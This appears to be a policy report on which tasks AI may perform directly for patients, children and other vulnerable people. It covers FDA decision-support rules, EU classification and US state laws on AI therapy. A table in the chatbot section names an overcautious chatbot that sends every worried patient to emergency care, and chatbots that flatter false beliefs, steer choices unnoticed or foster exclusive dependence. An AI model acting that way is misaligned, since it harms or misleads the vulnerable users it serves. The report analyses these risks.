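# Which tasks AI may do directly for children, patients and other vulnerable people

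## What does it mean for AI to act directly on a vulnerable person?

Hospitals, schools, social services and technology companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) with people who may struggle to notice its mistakes or recover from them. Some of these systems talk directly to a patient or a child. Others give their output to a doctor, teacher or social worker, who reads it and decides what to do. Legislators, regulators and AI developers have begun to write rules that let AI do some tasks directly with the person but only assist a professional with others. These rules differ in how they word the distinction and in which tasks they allow AI to do directly.

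An AI tool acts directly on a patient when its output reaches them without a clinician reading it first. ChatGPT Health, a part of the chatbot ChatGPT that can draw on a user's medical records and fitness data, works this way. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* explains that a patient can ask it to compare a new test result with older ones or to summarise what has changed since their last appointment. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions. *New AI tool helps doctors to sift and synthesize patient data* (Otto, 2026) describes Chart Hero, which also searches patients' records, but for clinicians at Penn Medicine who want to know before a visit why a patient is coming to see them. Both tools might write much the same summary of the same blood test, but a doctor reads Chart Hero's summary before anything happens to the patient.

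*Direct action* means that an AI system's output reaches the vulnerable person, or changes what happens to them, without a professional approving it first, as with ChatGPT Health. In *support use*, the output goes to a responsible professional, who decides what to do with it. Chart Hero is an example. A responsible professional is someone with a licence or formal duty who is accountable for the outcome.

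Two further terms describe whether the AI has contact with the person served. In *frontline use*, the AI talks to, teaches, assesses or treats that person. *Back-office use* is support use in which the AI has no contact with them, as in note-taking, scheduling or sorting cases. Frontline use and direct action often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A program that tests a patient's hearing through headphones and sends the results to an audiologist is in frontline use, but it does not act directly because the audiologist makes the diagnosis. A program that removes patients from a waiting list when they fail to answer a letter has no contact with them, but it acts directly because it changes what happens to them and nobody approved the change.

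A product's description does not settle which of these it is. OpenAI presents Health as a support for medical care and says it does not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment. But patients read the chatbot's answers without a professional reviewing them first, so this is not support use in the sense above. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds a similar gap in European rules on software for clinicians. The law uses the software's intended purpose to distinguish informing a decision from driving it, but the software's influence in practice depends on how people behave, including how much they rely on its suggestions.

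### What counts as one task

"Advising a patient" could mean reading out a test result, explaining it, or recommending that the patient stop a drug. Anyone writing a rule about tasks has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Automation researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, and Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that AI extends that research without overturning it. Researchers in the field study which functions to automate, to what degree, and how automation affects people's performance and their capacity to take responsibility.

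The best-known division by function comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They separate four functions, which the care of a patient with diabetes can illustrate:

- Gathering information: a sensor under the skin measures the patient's blood sugar.
- Analysing it: software predicts that the level will fall too low overnight.
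- Choosing: the software selects a smaller dose of insulin.
- Acting: a pump delivers that dose.

Each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A hospital could fully automate the sensor and the forecast and leave the dose to a nurse. This makes the scheme useful to rule-writers, who can allow AI to perform the first two functions and reserve the third for people. But Schrills and Franke point out that such models describe a system's design, not how the design affects people's behaviour. The division of labour would look the same on paper whether the nurse weighed every suggested dose or accepted them all unread.

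Another distinction is how much of a single task the AI automates. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal analysis of European data protection law, separates AI that assists a medical decision from AI that makes the decision partly or wholly by itself. An app that classifies a skin lesion as benign or malignant is merely assisting if a doctor also looks at the original image and then decides. In a partly automated system, the AI decides and asks for human input in certain cases.

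*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compares three levels of automation for recognising a medicine and logging it. In the first version, the user checks the result before the system records it. The second records automatically and offers an undo, and the third is fully automatic. The researchers kept the recognition process, reminders and interface layout the same so that they could compare how people responded to the level of automation alone. All three versions are direct action, even the first, because the patient who checks the screen may well catch a misread pill box but is not a responsible professional.

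Tasks can also be sorted by what is at stake. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving routine, low-risk, reversible tasks almost entirely to AI, while learning, health and emotional support may call for explanation, consent or escalation to a human. The paper's opening example, in which an older adult misses a dose of medication, shows how hard this sorting can be. Software can send another reminder and a robot can fetch the pills, but neither step establishes whether the person forgot, is confused, has side effects or has decided to refuse. The stakes depend on that reason as well as on the task. A second reminder is trivial help for someone who forgot, but it puts pressure on someone who refused and may be dangerous for someone with side effects.

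### The function the scheme leaves out

Parasuraman and colleagues were writing about people who operate machines. A patient or child who talks to a chatbot both operates it and is affected by it. One such effect is that the AI can keep up a relationship with them, which is not among the four functions.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from one-off exchanges with AI to sustained social engagement. Drawing on psychology, it lists three features of close human relationships: each party's behaviour affects the other (interdependence), the relationship would lose its character with a different partner (irreplaceability), and past exchanges shape later ones (continuity). A chatbot that remembers its user and adapts to them can give the impression of all three. Kirk and colleagues hold that the user's perception is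 what counts, whether or not the AI feels anything. Even a simple program can create that perception. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work for months on ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

A relationship is also harder to supervise than a dose of medicine, which a doctor can review in full before approving. The hundredth goodnight message to a lonely teenager may read just like the first, and a reviewer who saw only that message would find nothing wrong with it. Long-term evidence is limited too. Kirk and colleagues note that much of the research on how people interact with computers comes from single-session experiments.

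### Two accounts of vulnerability

In this report, a vulnerable person is someone less able than most to spot, resist or recover from harm in a given situation because of age, illness, dependence or circumstances. Ethicists disagree about how much vulnerability depends on the situation.

On the older account, people are vulnerable because they belong to a fixed group, such as children, patients or older people. This account comes largely from medical research, where investigators had exploited and harmed members of particular groups. *Ethics in Practice and Ethnography* identifies it in the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics, and in the Declaration of Helsinki, its international counterpart for doctors. Both documents treat the members of a group as vulnerable, and owed special protection, because of a characteristic the members share.

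People in the same group can differ in how vulnerable they are. Palk, Bitta and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, examine why research projects sometimes exclude psychiatric inpatients while including outpatients. Capacity to consent, the obvious reason for excluding inpatients, varies widely among people with schizophrenia, and many score about as well as healthy volunteers. An inpatient who takes medication regularly and has specialist support may be more stable than an outpatient. An ethics committee that excludes all inpatients also denies them the test of capacity that it accepts for others. *Vulnerability, ageism, and health* similarly warns against inferring one person's vulnerability from a statistical link between old age and illness. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability*, argue that unclear ideas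 of vulnerability lead people to overprotect those who are labelled vulnerable and neglect those whose vulnerability nobody has identified.

The bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed thinking in "layers" instead. A person acquires and loses layers of vulnerability one at a time, and they may overlap. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells Luna's example of a woman who is vulnerable because she lives in a country that restricts women's reproductive rights, not simply because she is a woman. She is more vulnerable if she is also poor and cannot read. Each layer is a disposition that may stay dormant until some condition triggers it. Palk and colleagues give the example of a psychiatric diagnosis, which exposes a person to harm where people stigmatise mental illness but may not where they accept it. Some layers, which Luna calls cascade layers, produce others. For example, a student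 with an undiagnosed disorder cannot concentrate, fails her course and leaves university, which worsens her symptoms and then her friendships. An ethics committee that follows Luna's method lists all the layers, asks which are likely to be triggered, and deals with the cascade layers first.

### From research ethics to chatbots

In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) apply the layered view to chatbots that speak as if they cared. They object to lists of groups partly on practical grounds. They imagine a user who is 78, lives alone, manages heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, and ask which group's rule should apply. Applying the strictest rule piles restrictions on her, and applying the first rule that matches is arbitrary. They propose that a chatbot respond instead to five kinds of situation, which can overlap within one conversation.

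| Situation | What is at risk | How a sympathetic reply can do harm | Signs in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Bodily safety | It soothes the user, who puts off getting help | Injury, acute symptoms, talk of self-harm methods |
| Emotional | Control over strong feelings | It mirrors distress and so intensifies it | Escalating distress, requests for reassurance |
| Cognitive | Sound belief | It agrees with a false belief, and the user takes this as confirmation | Requests to confirm a suspicion, delusional ideas |
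| Autonomy | The user's own decisions | It steers the choice unnoticed, or takes it over | Handing over major choices, hints of coercion |
| Relational | Ties to other people | It becomes the user's main outlet and crowds others out | Declarations of exclusive intimacy, distress when the system is unavailable |

The chatbot does not need to diagnose anyone. If a user says that his neighbours are plotting against him, it can acknowledge his fear and decline to elaborate on the plot without deciding whether he has psychosis. Xu and colleagues also want the chatbot to discard its assessment of a user once the situation has passed, because a stored assessment would again become a label.

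The two accounts lead to different rules. The fixed-group account suggests screening users before they can use a system, usually by age. The provider of a health chatbot might, for example, admit only users aged 18 and over. A regulator can inspect this rule, and a company can show that it complied. But the rule excludes a 17-year-old who has managed a chronic illness for years and admits an adult who is confused and frightened. A situational rule would govern what the chatbot does during the conversation. If a user of any age describes an overdose, the chatbot should interrupt the conversation, say plainly that the situation is urgent and direct the user to emergency help.

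Xu and colleagues add that age checks are imperfect and that users learn which disclosures trigger restrictions. The second point applies at least as much to their own proposal, since a teenager who discovers that any mention of self-harm changes the conversation can stop mentioning it. Their rule that assessments expire is also hard to reconcile with the relational situation, which they say appears only across many conversations, so a system must remember a good deal to notice it. Luna's method was designed for a committee reviewing a written research plan, whereas a chatbot would have to identify and rank the layers during a conversation. Xu and colleagues concede that their requirements exceed what current systems reliably deliver.

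For children, they still keep an age-based baseline. They worry most that thousands of ordinary conversations will teach a child what to expect of a relationship before the child can question it. No single exchange contains a sign of this, so a system that relies on such signs will miss it. They would use age to raise the starting level of protection, but age alone would not determine the response. The two accounts therefore disagree less about minors than they first appear to. They disagree more sharply about adults, for whom a group-based rule must either name a category such as "patients" or "older people" or offer no special protection.

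### Six sample tasks

Six everyday tasks make these distinctions concrete. Each has a simple name that covers more than one version of the work.

- Booking an appointment. The AI might only offer free slots, or it might judge how soon the patient needs to be seen.
- Explaining a maths exercise to a 12-year-old, with hints or with the full solution.
- Taking a patient's history before a visit. A fixed questionnaire would do, but the AI could also choose its own follow-up questions and suggest a cause.
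- Renewing a blood-pressure prescription, which involves checking recent readings and side effects as well as issuing the drug.
- Talking at night with a distressed 15-year-old, once or every night for months.
- Drafting a social worker's note about a child. Someone, or something, has to choose which remarks from a home visit go into the file.

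## When may software advise a patient, and when only a clinician?

Under American law, software that advises on a patient's care may count as a medical device, depending partly on who reads the advice. A medical device is a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, among other medical purposes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted from that definition some clinical decision support, which is software that gives information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January 2026 with a small correction to the 6 January version, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, reproduces the text in *2026 FDA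 Guidance* (2026).

Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- Input: it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor.
- Content: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
- Reader: it supports a health care professional or gives recommendations to one.
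- Independent review: it enables the professional to examine the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Whether software meets the input criterion can depend on how often a measurement is taken. The FDA counts a single glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but counts the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. A program that checks those readings every 30 minutes and warns of low blood sugar is therefore a device, even though the warning goes to a doctor.

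For patients, the reader criterion matters most. FDA defines a professional as anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, including nurses, pharmacists and clinical social workers. Software that makes recommendations to a patient or family caregiver fails the criterion and remains a device, even if its recommendations are simple and accurate. One of FDA's examples is a program that calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a person with diabetes from their carbohydrate intake, blood glucose and expected exercise. Congress exempted some software that supports professionals, but none that advises patients directly.

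FDA recommends that developers meet the independent-review criterion by stating the intended user and the required data, explaining in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and showing what is known and unknown about the particular patient. In one of its examples, a program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for an oncologist, using a database of clinical studies. It provides the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it is exempt. Another program ranks depression treatments in the same way but does neither of these things, so it is a device. The criterion depends on whether the software allows a doctor to review the basis for its rankings, so the chemotherapy program would remain exempt even if a doctor accepted every ranking without reading the studies.

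### When there is no time to check

FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the independent-review criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to examine the reasons. It also cites automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A doctor may follow bad advice, or may miss something because the software did not raise it, and FDA holds that urgency makes both errors more likely. (How often professionals catch such errors when they do have time is a matter for experiments.)

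For example, FDA does not intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, provided a professional considers the result. It does intend to regulate the same program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Likewise, FDA would not regulate a program that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to conservative treatment or a surgical referral, for a professional to review. It would regulate one that does this for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment.

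These examples leave many cases between them unsettled. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. FDA puts software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure in the time-critical group without stating how far in advance the software predicts it.

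The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance dealt with urgency under the reader criterion, and the 2026 version moves it to the independent review criterion. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns that many readers mistook this for a loosening of the rules, but urgent tools are still devices.

FDA has relaxed its treatment of single recommendations. It reads the reader criterion as covering options that inform a professional's judgement, so a list of treatments can pass but one specific directive fails. Under the 2022 guidance, this gave developers a reason to add a second-best treatment just to make a list. FDA now says that if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, it will exercise enforcement discretion, which means choosing not to enforce a rule that applies to the software. The software is still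 legally a device, and FDA could change its policy without new legislation. The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how FDA will judge whether a recommendation was the only appropriate one.

### One antibiotic recommendation in three versions

Suppose a program uses a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use to recommend one approved antibiotic to a doctor. This matches one of FDA's examples of enforcement discretion, provided that no other choice is appropriate and the developer gives the doctor enough information to check the recommendation. If the program also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would fail the input criterion and FDA would regulate it.

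If the program shows the same recommendation to the patient, it fails the reader criterion and the discretion for single recommendations no longer applies, because Congress wrote the exemption for professionals. The distinction also has a practical basis, since a doctor can judge whether the infection is bacterial and whether the drug will interact with another, while most patients cannot.

In the third version, the program explains to the patient what antibiotics do, why they fail against viruses and which side effects are common, but it makes no recommendation for that patient. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications*, its main policy on health apps, does not classify software for general patient education as a medical device.

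A chatbot can move between the last two versions within a minute. For example, a patient might ask how antibiotics work, then describe a sore throat and ask which antibiotic to take. A leaflet's legal status is easier to settle in advance because a leaflet can't respond to what the patient says.

### What FDA leaves alone

A product that meets the definition of a device may still be allowed, and FDA does not review all such products. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) describes three classes of device with increasing levels of control. The lowest-risk devices generally need no review before sale. The maker of a low- to moderate-risk device usually shows that it is as safe and effective as one already on the market, or asks FDA to classify a new type. The maker of a high-risk device must show that the device itself is safe and effective.

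FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software that patients use by themselves. One example in the summary offers people with a psychiatric diagnosis a "skill of the day", a coping technique they can open when they feel more anxious. Another sends information, reminders and encouragement to people recovering from addiction. The policy on health apps goes further by including apps that turn a checklist of common symptoms into a list of possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. All of these products act directly on people who may well be vulnerable, and no regulator has checked them.

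Wellness software is further outside FDA's reach, because the statute excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with a disease. Jones Day's *A Relaxing 2026* reports that in January 2026 FDA updated its guidance on which wellness functions are exempt and which low-risk products it leaves alone. But labelling or features that refer to disease or suggest clinical decisions can bring a low-risk product back under FDA oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. MedTech Dive reports that in 2024 the sensor maker Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives users personalised wellness recommendations from their glucose readings, and that the company said it needed no submission to FDA. But a program that used those readings to tell users how much insulin to inject would be a device.

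For devices that FDA reviews, the maker can seek approval for prescription or over-the-counter sale. To sell over the counter, it has to show that people can use the device safely and effectively without a prescriber. This is the main legal route by which software may advise a patient with no clinician involved. A prescription is a limited safeguard, at least for a chatbot, because the doctor approves the tool but not each reply, so the chatbot still advises the patient directly.

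### How FDA has treated generative AI for patients

On 6 November 2025, FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to consider a version of this question. FDA had by then authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, none of them for mental health. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records the discussion of an imaginary therapy chatbot built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A doctor would prescribe it to adults aged 22 and over with major depression who were not in therapy. FDA then removed the safeguards from the scenario step by step.

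The committee saw earlier and wider access, especially in rural areas, as benefits of the prescribed version. It wanted a professional to evaluate the patient first, because drug use or a metabolic condition can cause psychiatric symptoms. It also wanted the doctor and patient to have a plan in case the symptoms got worse.

FDA then asked about selling the chatbot over the counter, first to people with a diagnosis and then to people the chatbot itself would diagnose. Committee members were more comfortable with it treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. They suggested trials might have to show that the autonomous device does as well as one with human involvement. They also thought the device should have a way to confirm that the user has a diagnosed depressive disorder. That check would help only with the first group, because the second has no diagnosis to confirm.

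Finally, FDA extended the chatbot to patients aged 21 and under. The committee wanted large trials run by specialists, a device designed for each age group, and input from child psychiatrists. It also suggested training prescribers and sharing the device's data with the prescribing doctor, so at least some of the committee's safeguards depended on a clinician staying involved.

The committee's advice does not bind FDA. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, which include the chatbots that most people use.

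In 2026 the FDA began allowing some patient-facing generative AI to be used without prior authorisation, although it has not yet settled how to review such products. MedTech Dive reports that a pilot called TEMPO exempts participants from the authorisation requirement while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

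Sources disagree on whether FDA has authorised any generative AI device through its normal review. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that FDA had not. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) states that on 23 December 2025 FDA cleared a language-model function, made by the company UpDoc, for use under clinician supervision. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. The department may not count such a hybrid as a generative AI device, but neither source explains the discrepancy.

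### From a yes-or-no test to a scale

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published in August 2026, stresses that it changes no policy and is not even draft guidance. It is still the clearest indication of how FDA is thinking about patients as users.

The paper places each software function on two scales. One measures how independently the function acts, from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting under supervision and then alone. The other measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives several of the paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low. Telling someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although the software only supplies words. Prescribing antibiotics autonomously for a confirmed strep throat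 ranks below starting stroke treatment autonomously. (Utah is already running pilots of AI prescribing.)

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry greater risk because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. Under the decision-support guidance, software loses the exemption if its reader is a patient. On the scales, a patient reader would instead move a function some distance towards higher risk, and recommending hydrocortisone for a rash might stay near the bottom.

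Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree, which can increase during a conversation as replies become more specific and personal. A chatbot can direct a patient without using words such as "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make its advice less directive. FDA also counts excessive caution as an error. A chatbot that sends every worried patient to the emergency department causes unnecessary care and anxiety, and users may stop believing it.

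The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises device makers, strongly favours this exchange, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a product that will soon change. That is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for testing less before launch, because monitoring finds some failures only after they have reached patients, and patients with no clinician present may not recognise or report them.

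### The international grid and the European rule

FDA's scales resemble an older grid, published in 2014 by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. The grid sorts medical software into four categories, with IV the highest risk, based on how serious the patient's situation is and what part the software plays. Software informs a decision when it offers options or background, and drives it when it guides the next step, for example by sorting patients by urgency.

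| Patient's situation | Software informs the decision | Software drives the decision | Software diagnoses or treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

Under a note to the grid, regulators should treat a serious situation as critical when lay users use the software without support from specialised professionals, which raises the software's category by one. A program that recommends an antibiotic for a serious infection would probably be in category II when a doctor reads the recommendation and category III when a patient reads it alone. The note does not apply to non-serious situations, so software that advises on a mild rash keeps its category. American law is stricter because its decision-support exemption excludes all advice for patients, although FDA's enforcement discretion restores some of the distinction between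 serious and non-serious situations in practice.

The European Union classifies software under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if it could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. From class IIa upwards, an independent body must assess the product before sale, while makers of most class I devices can declare conformity themselves.

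Rule 11 does not mention who receives the advice, so the antibiotic recommendation would be in the same class whether it went to a doctor or a patient. The doctor's version has no exemption like the American one. Other provisions of the Regulation require a device for lay people to suit their skills and circumstances, so the patient's version would still have to meet extra requirements. The EU AI Act adds separate duties.

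Manufacturers have long complained that Rule 11 leaves almost no decision-support software in class I, the lowest risk class. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision, as part of a wider simplification of device law, that would bring the rule closer to the IMDRF's international grid and allow more low-risk software in class I. The existing rule applies until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a replacement. If the revision follows the grid but omits its note on lay users, software for patients would be regulated more lightly without the safeguard that the note provides.

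### Medical advice with a disclaimer

These rules apply only to products with a medical purpose, and a general chatbot's provider can say that its product has none, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT Health. Critics object that this rewards the wrong companies. A small firm that builds a symptom checker for one disease, tests it and says plainly what it is for may have to meet FDA's requirements, while a chatbot that answers the same question for far more people does not, because its provider says that the answer is not medical advice. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside FDA's purview. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told the outlet that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

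Defenders of the present rule reply that a regulator needs a purpose to test a product against. FDA notes that every digital mental health device it has authorised so far is for a specific condition, which determines whom a trial should enrol and what counts as improvement. A general chatbot is not tied to a condition in this way. If possible medical use were enough to make a product a device, search engines and encyclopaedias would be devices too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) similarly urges FDA not to apply the word "device" to tools outside the statutory definition. It was one of more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

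The reply works well for a general model that happens to receive a medical question. It works less well for a product built around health, because American law does not treat a disclaimer as conclusive. FDA's executive summary for the 2025 meeting defines intended use as the objective intent of those responsible for the product. Evidence of that intent includes their statements, the product's design and how they distribute it. A feature that imports a patient's medical records and compares their test results over time looks like evidence of a medical purpose, whatever its terms of use. European law gives the provider more control, since it defines intended purpose by what the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation.

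FDA has not said how it would apply its test to such a product. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA's August discussion paper does not address which generative AI functions are devices. That paper's remark about "talk to your doctor" concerns how risky a device is, not whether a chatbot is one. Covington adds that formal policy could be months or years away.

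The most natural reading of the American test would regulate only dedicated health features. A company could then withdraw those features and leave patients to paste their test results into the ordinary chat window, where they would get similar advice from a product with no declared medical purpose and perhaps fewer medical safeguards.

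## Which mental health tasks does the law reserve for licensed people?

American states can regulate AI in mental health care through their licensing of therapists, whether or not a product is a medical device. A legislature can name the tasks that only a licensed person may do. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), in force since 1 August 2025, is an early and detailed example. Under the Act, a therapist may use AI for administrative and supplementary support but not for therapeutic communication.

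| Category | Definition | Examples in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative support | Helps a licensed professional deliver therapy and involves no communication | Scheduling and reminders, billing, drafting messages about logistics |
| Supplementary support | Helps a licensed professional deliver therapy, involves no therapeutic communication and is not administrative | Keeping records and therapy notes, analysing anonymised data to track progress, finding referrals |
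| Therapeutic communication | Any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is meant to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural health concerns | Exploring a client's thoughts and feelings, suggesting strategies, comforting someone in distress, agreeing on goals or a treatment plan with the client, giving feedback on behaviour |

Therapeutic communication is a broad category that includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress, which friends do every day and chatbots do readily. The definition of administrative support is awkward because it excludes communication, even though reminders and messages are communication. The legislators probably meant to exclude only therapeutic communication, as Colorado's later law does.

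A therapist who uses AI for support remains fully responsible for its outputs and may not allow it to:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication;
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

An AI-written treatment plan is lawful if a therapist reviews it, but AI may not detect a client's emotions even with a therapist's review. Software that analysed a client's voice and told only the therapist that the client sounded depressed would break the rule. So the Act forbids some uses of AI that only support the therapist, as well as direct action by AI.

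A therapist who records or transcribes a session and uses AI for supplementary support, such as writing the notes, needs the client's written consent. The therapist must also tell the client in writing that AI is involved and what it is for. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later. A therapist who types rough notes from memory and asks an AI tool to tidy them does not need consent under the Act.

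These limits on delegation apply to psychologists, social workers, counsellors and several other professions. They do not apply to psychiatrists, because the Illinois General Assembly left physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional.

Another provision bars everyone, including technology companies, from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, through online AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people with their own experience of mental illness or addiction, and publicly available self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances.

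It is unclear whether this provision covers general chatbots. The Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health, and talking a user through a panic attack might fit that definition. But the self-help exemption suggests legislators were mainly concerned with products that claim to be therapy.

### Nevada, Utah and California

Nevada acted slightly earlier. Its governor signed its law on 5 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 July, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) restricts clinicians, including psychiatrists, more than the Illinois Act does. They may not use AI in providing care directly to a patient, and may use it only for administrative support such as scheduling, billing and organising session notes.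 They must check the accuracy of what it produces for billing and session notes. A clinician who breaks these rules is guilty of unprofessional conduct and may face discipline from a licensing board.

Under the Nevada law, a company may not state or imply that its AI can provide professional mental health care, or describe it as a therapist, counsellor or doctor. It also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. The word "specifically" probably excludes most general chatbots, because their developers did not build them for therapy, even if many people use them for it.

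Nevada also bars public schools from using AI to perform the duties of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker that relate to pupils' mental health. The rule therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that helps pupils choose courses or one that a pupil uses privately. Counsellors may use AI for administrative work, and they may use it while counselling pupils if they follow a state policy. The state's Department of Education must write that policy and include a way to examine the AI's accuracy and efficacy.

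Utah permits mental health chatbots and regulates how companies run them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (HB 452, 2025) took effect on 7 May 2025. It covers generative AI that holds conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a therapist, if the supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe it can. A disclaimer therefore does not necessarily take a product outside the law. The law does not cover tools that only give scripted output, such as guided meditations, or tools that only match people with human therapists.

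The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, whenever the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. The supplier may not sell users' health information or what they type, or use a conversation to choose which products to advertise to the user. It may share health information only in limited circumstances. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation.

Utah's law also gives suppliers a defence if the state accuses them of unlawful or unprofessional conduct, including practising without a licence, under its licensing law. To use it, a supplier must file a written safety policy with the state and follow it. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in development and how the chatbot responds to an acute risk of physical harm. It must also describe testing, before launch and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater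 risk than therapy with a licensed human. This standard is demanding, but the supplier runs the tests itself, and the law does not require the state to approve the results before launch.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) restricts how AI systems present themselves, but it does not reserve any task for licensed people. State law already barred unlicensed people from using titles that imply a health care licence. The bill lets licensing boards enforce those rules against companies that develop or deploy AI. It also prohibits any wording, in a system's advertising or its functions, that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. The bill covers every licensed health profession. A chatbot that calls itself "Dr Lee, psychologist" would violate it, but the chatbot could offer the same advice without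 a violation if it said it was an AI and its wording did not imply a licence in some other way.

### The laws of 2026

Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) describes the next group of laws.

| State | Takes effect | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2026 | Therapists may not let AI communicate therapeutically with a client unless they take part live. Companies may not claim that AI provides psychotherapy. |
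| Maine | July 2026 | Offering AI therapy without a licensed professional is an unfair trade practice. |
| Rhode Island | January 2027 | Only a licensed professional may conduct therapy. Therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or treatment plans. |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Nobody may advertise or represent AI as a qualified mental health professional. |
| Vermont | June 2026 | AI may not deliver mental health services independently. |

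Sources disagree about when Rhode Island's law took effect. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey on an app maker's website, lists it as in force since 22 June 2026. Vermont's law makes an exception for approved research, according to DHInsights.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists these five states along with Illinois and Nevada, though "ban" describes some of the laws only loosely. Tennessee's law covers only what a company says about its AI (Sutton, *Tennessee Joins States Regulating Use of AI in Mental Health*), so it is closer to California's law on titles than to the Illinois Act. Idaho passed a law similar to Tennessee's at about the same time, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

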